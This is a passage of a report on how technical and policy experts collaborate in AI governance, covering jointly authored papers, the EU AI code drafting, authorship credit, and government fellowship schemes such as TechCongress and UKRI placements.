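The reviewers' comments persuaded the team to narrow the subject from trust in general to "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. A regulator can check a company's claim that it deletes user data after 30 days, but not a claim that it respects privacy. Narrowing the subject presumably removed some disagreements too. Brundage and colleagues admit that it was difficult to make sure every author supported everything, and they used footnotes to clarify who had contributed what.

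Footnotes can also settle disagreements about terms. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explain in one footnote that they use "open-source" more loosely than many computer scientists do. In another, they say they avoid "general-purpose AI" because the EU AI Act gives it a legal meaning. They also warn that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a regulation, which a legislator's aide might not otherwise realise.

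### From a policy aim to a research question

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) aims to list the technical work that AI policy needs. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Ben Bucknall, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, led the team of 33 authors. Their first literature search found nothing. They asked five experts to look for weaknesses in their approach, and held interviews and focus groups with more than 30 people. The paper includes 101 example questions for researchers and a two-page brief for policymakers.

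In a talk with the same title as the paper, Bucknall (2024) explains that technical work can identify problems that need a policy, inform a choice between policies, or enhance a policy by supplying the tools to enforce it. The paper sorts this work by the action needed (assess, access, verify or secure) and by its target (data, compute, models or deployed systems). Two further categories, putting policies into practice and monitoring the whole field, apply across the others.

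Three of Bucknall's examples show how the sorting works. The policy aims and remaining choices in this table are illustrations:

| Policy aim | Category | Technical question | Choice left to policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous models off the market | Assess models | What can this model do? | How much risk to accept |
| Enforce limits on training data | Verify data | Did the developer train the model on the data it declared? | Which data to forbid |
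| Let people know when a machine wrote something | Verify deployed systems | Can a hidden mark in the text identify it? | How many false accusations to tolerate |

The last row is about watermarking. One method secretly divides the possible words into two halves at each step and makes the model favour one half. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words. A 200-word text by a person will contain about 100 favoured words by chance. If the model picks favoured words 70% of the time, a 200-word text by the model will contain about 140. A detector that flags any such text with at least 128 will catch about 97% of the model's texts and wrongly flag about one human text in 20,000.

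If a student rewrites half of the model's words, the count falls to about 120, and the detector misses nearly nine in ten of these texts. Lowering the threshold to 120 would catch about half of them, but it would also flag about three in every 1,000 human texts. A technical researcher can look for a watermark that survives rewriting, but someone else should decide how many honest students a school may accuse. Bucknall states that technical work should serve political and social solutions, not replace them.

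### Who took up the questions?

At least three later documents cite the paper: *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which also sets out a research agenda as a list of open problems, and *Beyond Training* (2026), on governing AI models while they are in use. A citation shows that the writers knew of the paper and thought it relevant, but not that anyone chose a project because of it.

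The European think tank interface reports in its summary, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, that the 101 questions are also in an online repository. If researchers could register their work there under the question it addresses, anyone could easily see which questions had attracted work.

The paper's ideas may have spread further through its authors' later work than through citations. Bucknall went on to lead a chapter of an international report on AI safety. Reuel and three of her co-authors were among the nine people who drafted the safety chapter of an EU code for AI companies. The European Commission announced those appointments on 30 September 2024 (IEU Monitoring, 2024), about ten weeks after the paper came out. But the Commission may have chosen the four for the same expertise that led them to write the paper, in which case the paper itself made no difference to their appointment.

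### A report that governments asked for

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in January 2025. A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the text and accepted comments where they saw fit.

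This process makes the report hard to dismiss as the work of one company or campaign. A minister can cite it knowing that their own government's nominee may have reviewed it. Its list of nominating countries includes China and India but not the United States. The tradeoff is that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, which would probably have been difficult to get past so many reviewers.

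The report doesn't show what its reviewers asked the writers to change. The UN's climate panel publishes its reviewers' comments and its replies to them, and the AI report could do the same. The AI report could also appear more often. The 2026 edition reports that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, the figure would triple before the next annual edition.

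### When the draft becomes a rulebook

Joint drafting has more immediate consequences when companies can use the text to comply with a law. The EU AI Act called for a code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose models could meet their duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says 13 independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The drafters came from computer science, AI law and governance, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. This group included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

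Officials first planned to work in private and opened up the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Even so, only ten preselected people could speak at each working group meeting, while the others sent written questions or filled in questionnaires (MediaLaws, *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*). The first draft alone drew 354 written responses, according to the European Commission.

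In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters explain that they had assumed 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties. But the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could soon cover hundreds of models. A voluntary code can't change the law, so they urged the Commission to update the threshold. They also asked for reviews of the code, perhaps every two years, and for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

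The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible EU commissioner, objected to an earlier draft of the code. It cited case law under which only the legislator may adopt the rules essential to a subject. As at Geneva, the worry is that experts end up making a partly political choice, in this case about which risks companies must test for. The code is less binding than a law, however. As Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out, companies that don't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in other ways.

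### What does a signature mean?

Readers might assume that everyone who signs a paper agrees with it. In these documents, few people had to:

| Document | Writers | Who stands behind the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | 59 | The five lead authors |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | 24 | No author has to |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | 33 | The two lead authors |
| Samwald and colleagues, 2025 | 9 | All nine, in a joint statement that supports the chapter overall |
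| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | More than 30 | The chair is responsible, but the text need not represent even his views |

*Open Problems* has 33 authors, but as many as 31 of them may not support a given recommendation in it, so a headline that said "33 experts call for" it could be wrong. The disclaimers are useful because they let a chip engineer vouch for the part on chips without taking a position on watermarks. If every author had to agree with everything, the papers would probably have fewer authors or say less.

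But the disclaimers also make it easy to sign a paper. Anderljung and colleagues count detailed feedback and taking part in a workshop on a draft as author contributions. Most medical journals, by contrast, expect every author to approve the final version and accept responsibility for the work. Loose rules make it possible for a well-known person to add authority to a paper as an author while doing little of the work. Nothing in these papers shows that this happened, but a reader often couldn't tell if it had.

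The order of names can help readers see who contributed most. After the five leads, the 2020 report lists its authors roughly by contribution, and Bengio, probably the most famous of them, is 58th of 59. A paper would be clearer still if it listed the sections each author wrote or checked, and any recommendation they reject. A policy practitioner could then see whether the chip expert agreed with the proposal on chips.

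### Companies writing about their own regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper argues that self-regulation probably won't be enough and considers licences for developing or releasing advanced models. One wouldn't expect this from a company trying to avoid rules, but licences can also protect established companies from new competitors, as Deborah Raji feared when Congress discussed them later that year.

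Excluding company staff would remove many of the people who know how developers train and release models. The paper lists everyone's affiliation and states that their employers don't necessarily endorse it. This disclaimer lets employees support rules their company dislikes, but it also lets the company benefit from a reputation for supporting regulation without committing to anything.

The EU tried to separate advice from drafting in its AI code, having learned from its 2018 code on disinformation. Auditors thought the earlier code let companies commit to the minimum, according to Euronews (2024). This time the EU chose drafters with no financial interests in the outcome, as they explain in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies put their case in separate workshops, and the European Commission promised to share the minutes with all participants. The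 international report divides these roles similarly, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among its reviewers.

Independent drafters can still give way to companies. After criticism of the third draft, work on the EU code paused, and developers were consulted further before the final version came out. Comparing the last two drafts with the minutes would show which requests the drafters accepted, though not whether they did so because the companies were right.

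### Who writes with whom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a related divide between safety researchers, whom they define as working on problems such as loss of control, and ethics researchers, who work on present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

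One study of AI safety and ethics researchers found that 83.1% of their collaborations stayed within one field. The figures imply that out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 between ethics researchers and 17 between the two groups. If people had chosen partners at random, about 49 would have been between the two groups.

The divide may be less sharp than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, but they classify 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. Their percentages are exactly consistent with only two groups, so they seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Leaving them out would exclude the people most likely to work across the divide.

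They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and has little to do with safety or ethics. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

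Bengio and colleagues say that the first international report, published in 2025, covered bias, privacy and copyright, and that they narrowed the second edition to risks from the most advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller criticise the first report for largely neglecting bias, but that criticism fits the second edition better.

The study did not look at policy researchers, and it left out preprints. The author lists of the papers in this section show roughly how often the same people write on policy. *Frontier AI Regulation* shares seven of its 24 authors with the 2020 report, and two of the seven, Markus Anderljung and Sara Hooker, also co-wrote *Open Problems*. Three well-known papers are far too few to measure a field, but they suggest that policy research has some regular go-betweens too.

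### Are mixed papers more accurate or more influential?

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, can now be compared with later events. It said that existing models did not yet seem to pose severe risks to public safety, but that the next generation might. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The paper also advised regulators to look beyond compute when deciding which models to cover. GPT-5 later illustrated the reason, since it was more capable than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train.

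Both judgements have held up well, but a team of machine learning researchers might have made them without help from policy analysts. A fair test would give the same question to technical, policy and mixed teams and have experts count the errors without knowing who wrote what.

Influence on policy is just as hard to establish. The paper called for developers to report to regulators, and nearly four months later President Biden's executive order required some of them to do so. That requirement could have come from the paper, from conversations with its authors or from officials who had the same idea. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that commented on the EU code, says the final version reflects most of its recommendations. But the code had more than 1,000 contributors, and others had probably asked for many of the same things.

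The EU's successive drafts allow a better test than counting citations. A researcher could look for proposals that only one group had made and that were missing from one draft but appeared in the next in similar words. Such matches would be reasonably good evidence of instrumental use. The test would miss conceptual use, as when an official reads *Open Problems* and decides not to require a watermark that anyone could remove.

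### Who gets the credit?

A joint paper rarely helps everyone's career equally. Most people will shorten *Open Problems* to "Reuel et al.", which leaves out her co-lead, Bucknall, and 31 other authors. A computer science department may give little credit for a policy brief, while a think tank may care more about the brief than about the 101 research questions.

Anderljung and colleagues tried several ways of sharing credit. They list the six lead authors and then the other 18, each group in alphabetical order, and use asterisks to mark who did more of the writing and who did more of the editing. They also ask readers to cite all six leads by name, though few people are likely to do this when "et al." is shorter. The EU code has separately authored chapters, so Samwald and colleagues get credit for the part they wrote. The international report lists lead writers, chapter leads and other contributors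 by role, and names the nine staff from the UK AI Security Institute who helped run the project.

Roytburg and Miller suggest conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Including both kinds of reviewer seems a good idea, because a machine learning expert may not recognise a good legal argument. But requiring co-authors would also encourage people to add someone from the other field at the last minute. A conference could discourage this by asking for a sentence on what each author changed. A policy researcher might write that they found the agency had no power to carry out the paper's first recommendation, which is an important contribution even if the only change was to delete a paragraph.

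## Which collaborations lasted, and why?

Markus Anderljung, who works on policy, and Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, worked together on three policy papers between 2020 and 2024. This is a lasting collaboration, meaning joint work or regular advice that continues after the formal arrangement ends. Staying connected on LinkedIn doesn't count, and neither does a bill that survives after the fellow who drafted it leaves. Few schemes check whether collaborations last, so most of the evidence is about who got a permanent job or planned to meet again.

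### From fellow to staffer

TechCongress has the clearest numbers on lasting collaborations, because it counts the fellows who join the permanent staff and so go on advising Congress. Two of its earliest fellows stayed on, one with Senator Ron Wyden and one with Senator Brian Schatz, according to *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*. By June 2025, TechCongress counted 30 full-time congressional staff among its 123 fellows. In December the count rose to 35 out of 130, after five of that year's 14 fellows took permanent jobs. The original placements, published alongside *Reflections from TechCongress Programs Intern, Christina You*, show that four of the five stayed with the office or committee that had hosted them, while the fifth moved to a senator's office that had hosted a different fellow.

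TechCongress' mid-2026 job advertisement for a *Vice President of Expansion* gives a lower figure of 31 out of more than 146, without explaining the difference. The larger total seems to include the 16 fellows who arrived in January 2026 and were still in their placements. Depending on which count is right, between a fifth and just over a quarter of fellows have become congressional staff.

TechCongress first expected fellows to return to industry. Its founder, Travis Moore, changed the plan after deciding that technologists became far more useful the longer they stayed. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), he estimates that a fellow who produces one unit of work in the first year can produce three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. He doesn't say how he measured this, and the endowment funds TechCongress, so the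 numbers are best read as illustrating a large increase. He also wanted about 60 technologists on congressional staff by 2026, but even the higher count of TechCongress alumni is little more than half that.

Other programmes keep many more people. *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) reports that 87% of the 71 fellows graduating in August 2026 from the US Digital Corps, which brings early-career technologists into federal agencies, were continuing in full-time government roles. Those fellows were already federal employees, whereas a congressional office that hires its fellow has to find a salary for someone it previously had for free.

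### Pairs who kept meeting

The University of Oxford sends its last survey when the mentoring scheme ends, so it doesn't know how many pairs continued. Naomi Waltham-Smith, the music professor, and her peer mentor planned to continue. Another researcher's pairing led to a four-month, Oxford-funded placement at the energy department to help shape a consultation on carbon and nature markets. Oxford quotes the researcher as saying the collaboration has continued.

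Shared subject matter may help pairs stay together. When Oxford limited a cohort to climate, energy and the environment, several pairs planned joint seminars, research support or further mentoring, according to the University of Oxford's *One conversation at a time*. These were only plans, and the organisers don't say how many pairs in the mixed cohort made similar ones. Lancaster, an environment official who was paired with a professor of English, calls the difference between their backgrounds the scheme's greatest strength in *Peer mentoring and sustaining relationships*. Different backgrounds may be better for learning, while a common subject may make it easier to find something to do next.

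The UK's Government–University Pairing Scheme lasts twice as long, at one year. UPEN, a network of universities that work with policymakers, runs it with the Government Office for Science. UPEN's *Bridging Government and Academia* (2025) reports more than 100 applications and 26 pairs for the cohort that began in June 2025. Pairs meet monthly, shadow each other and attend a few sessions with the whole cohort. Most participants already work on connecting research with policy, so a machine learning researcher new to government would be unusual. A typical pair might be a university's policy engagement manager and an official who manages a department's science strategy.

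In *Investing in what makes academic-policy engagement work*, Forster and Stevenson (2026) credit the scheme with "lasting collaboration and impact". They help to run it and wrote in April 2026, before the second cohort had finished. Their best example is a manager at Leeds Beckett University who planned to attend her partner's research conference and had invited him to speak at her university, which she hoped would lead to more collaboration between the two organisations. Participants' accounts do suggest that the monthly conversations were useful, whether or not the collaborations last, because they gave participants someone to ask about current problems.

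The Royal Society's Pairing Scheme was in its 22nd year in 2026, according to the Government Science and Engineering Profession's *Applications open for 2026 Royal Society Pairing Scheme*, but there seems to be no published count of how many pairs lasted.

### Eighteen months in a government department

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, runs fellowships that give both sides far more time. In 2021 its social science council spent £2.5 million to place 24 academics in government departments for up to 18 months. Benson-Egglenton and Flinders, in *Building bridges between research and policy*, found that fellows had contributed to international agreements and long-term environmental planning, and created tools that officials across Whitehall now use. But officials changed jobs so often that these gains were fragile. One host said that unless a fellow's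 work was fully embedded, somebody had to keep reminding colleagues about it. Benson-Egglenton and Flinders call short-term effects like these "thin" and contrast them with "thick" changes in how government uses research, which are harder to achieve.

The 2023 round was about twice the size, with 47 academics from 29 universities. Fellows spent three months planning a project with their hosts, twelve months working for them at least three days a week, and three months passing on what they had learned. A government placement could cost up to £170,000, of which UKRI paid 80%. *Stepping Up* (Morris and Tofts, 2025) evaluated the round using surveys, interviews, and focus groups with 32 of the fellows and 21 hosts. UKRI published the results in July 2026.

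Fellows learned a lot about how government works, and some were surprised by how rigorous its own research was. Hosts gained expertise and contacts. Effects on policy were harder to trace, but one fellow helped create an index of business confidence that the Scottish Government's economists have committed to using in their forecasts. A fellow from the 2021 round wrote a report that supported the case for a new post, and the job description cited the report.

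Morris and Tofts compared what three fellows said about their influence in focus groups with what the same fellows reported to the funder, and found the official reports much more definite. The evaluators aren't entirely independent, because both work at University College London, which supplied seven of the 47 fellows, and Tofts coordinates policy fellowships there. They still report plenty of problems.

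Many fellows wanted to stay in contact with their hosts, but staff turnover made this difficult, especially around the 2024 general election. A fellow from the 2021 round kept in touch for about six months, by which time almost all the people they had worked with had moved and the organisation was restructuring. Another pointed out that losing security clearance meant losing the staff directory, so they would have to ask the five people they still knew to find out who worked on a subject. The department invited former fellows to a one-hour call every three months, but this fellow thought the calls were useless for continuing the work.

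Going back to a university was also difficult, which gave researchers good reasons not to volunteer for more policy work. One fellow had expected to publish a lot but could not present the work at conferences or write journal articles about it. Another said their university would have valued an academic paper more than the government report they had written, although the report was having a big effect. Many had also kept some of their university duties during the placement, which one described as "doing two jobs".

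### What keeps people working together?

A shared product gives people a reason to meet again. In the Oxford placement, that was a consultation, and for Anderljung and Hooker it was another paper. But a product can outlast the collaboration. Scottish officials could keep using the business index without calling the fellow who helped build it. Waltham-Smith and her partner planned to continue just by commenting on each other's work. A product probably helps, particularly if it needs regular updating, as a guide to testing AI models would.

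More time makes a fellow more useful but doesn't seem to make the relationships last. Fellows and hosts told Morris and Tofts that 18 months was too short to finish many projects, and the evaluators recommend two years. Yet the fellow who lost touch after six months had spent more than two years building those relationships, while some Oxford pairs continued after half a year of monthly meetings.

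It is harder to tell how much a host's request for help matters. Congressional offices choose to take TechCongress fellows, and in seven of the ten early cases, the main reason was the member's committee assignments. An office with a seat on a technology committee still needs advice when the fellowship ends, which may be why it hires the fellow. But UKRI's hosts also asked for help and described the projects they wanted, and many still lost contact. The person who asked may leave, or a new minister may not care about the subject. Asking for a specialist also doesn't guarantee getting one. Of the 49 projects UKRI's hosts offered in 2023, five attracted no applicants and 15 attracted only one.

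The best-supported explanation for why some collaborations lasted is that an institution maintained the connection when people changed jobs. The Foreign Office brings its current fellows together with about 20 former ones every six months, so a former fellow whose contacts have all left can still meet their successors. The UK AI Security Institute kept its ties with Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung after they left their full-time posts, and project staff maintained the connection in the congressional matching scheme. The causation could also run the other way, because a department that already values outside advice is more likely to set up a network.

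Morris and Tofts recommend an alumni network with a closed LinkedIn group, an annual gathering and an online update. This would help people find each other after changing jobs, but it wouldn't restore a lapsed security clearance or give a busy official a reason to reply. A department that wants continued advice should therefore also give each former fellow a named contact, and appoint a new one when that contact leaves.

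### Would they have stayed in touch anyway?

Selection could explain much of this. Khan lists sincerity among the main lessons from eleven years of choosing TechCongress fellows. A programme that picks people who sincerely want to serve in Congress will produce more staffers, even if the fellowship changes nobody's plans. Someone who volunteers to meet a stranger every month might also have found a collaborator without a mentoring scheme.

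Morris and Tofts suggest following fellows' careers for up to ten years and comparing them with those of unsuccessful applicants who scored about as well for the same project. This is a good idea, but at most 29 of the 49 projects had a second applicant to compare. Following careers is feasible. A study they cite used LinkedIn and employers' websites to trace 87 former fellows of a Canadian health fellowship, and found that 32% held roles in both academia and another sector. Such people are well placed to maintain a link between the two, but the study had no comparison group.

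The Government–University Pairing Scheme could produce better evidence because it has about twice as many applicants as places. Its organisers could choose among suitable applicants by lottery, then ask both those chosen and those not chosen a year later whether they were working with someone from the other sector.

### How the arrangements compare

Few schemes record why collaborations end, so the last column is partly interpretation.

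| Arrangement | Duration | Who learns | Evidence on whether it lasts | Usual reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford peer mentoring | 6 months | Both | Weak: a few cases chosen by the organisers | The meetings stop when the scheme does |
| Government–University Pairing Scheme | 12 months | Both | Weak: participants' plans | Too early to say |
| Royal Society scheme | 1 week, with an optional return visit | Both, if the return visit happens | Weak: a few personal accounts | The pair has no further task |
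| Congressional matching scheme | Several months | Mostly staffers | Moderate: interviews and observation found no long-term relationships | Staffers go to the organisers instead |
| TechCongress | 10 to 12 months | Both | Moderate: counts of people hired, but no comparison group | The stipend ends and the office has no post |
| UKRI fellowships | 18 months | Both | Moderate: focus groups with most fellows, but no comparison group | Officials move and clearance lapses |
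| AI course for congressional staff | 3 days | Mostly staffers | None published | Participants go back to work |
| Research post at the UK AI Security Institute | 24 months | Both | Weak: individual accounts | The contract ends |
| Co-written paper | Until publication | Both | Weak: some authors write together again | The paper is finished |

### A six-month pairing on AI evaluations

The plan below is an untested proposal based on these schemes. It pairs a researcher who evaluates language models with a civil servant whose department is considering buying an AI system to summarise responses to public consultations. Together they write a two-page guide to judging a supplier's test results, with one worked example.

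The civil servant's manager should first confirm that the team wants the guide. The civil servant and the researcher then each name a colleague who will read the drafts and can take their place in the pairing if they change jobs. They also agree to use only public information, so that the researcher can publish the guide and both keep access to it after the pairing ends. A 15-minute call, as at Oxford, lets either person decline the match.

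| Month | Who mentors | What they discuss | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civil servant | Who will decide whether to buy the system, when, and what could change their mind | The researcher lists the evidence that would help |
| 2 | Researcher | What one published evaluation does and doesn't show | The civil servant writes down what a director would ask about it |
| 3 | Civil servant | How the department buys software, during a day the researcher spends with the team | They draft the guide |
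| 4 | Researcher | How to design a small test, during a visit to the researcher's workplace | They score 50 AI summaries of published consultation responses and add the results |
| 5 | Both | What confused the two colleagues when they tried the guide on a supplier's public claims | They rewrite those parts |
| 6 | Both | Who will update the guide, and whether the pair has a reason to continue | They hand it over, then set another date or stop |

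A year after the last meeting, someone who didn't organise the pairing should ask each person separately:

- When did you last work together or exchange advice, and what was it about?
- Has anyone used the guide to make a decision? Which one?
- If either of you has changed jobs, who took over the contact?

Recent joint work or regular advice would count as a lasting collaboration. If the two no longer speak, the collaboration hasn't lasted, even if the department still uses the guide. That may be fine if the department has made its decision and has no more questions.
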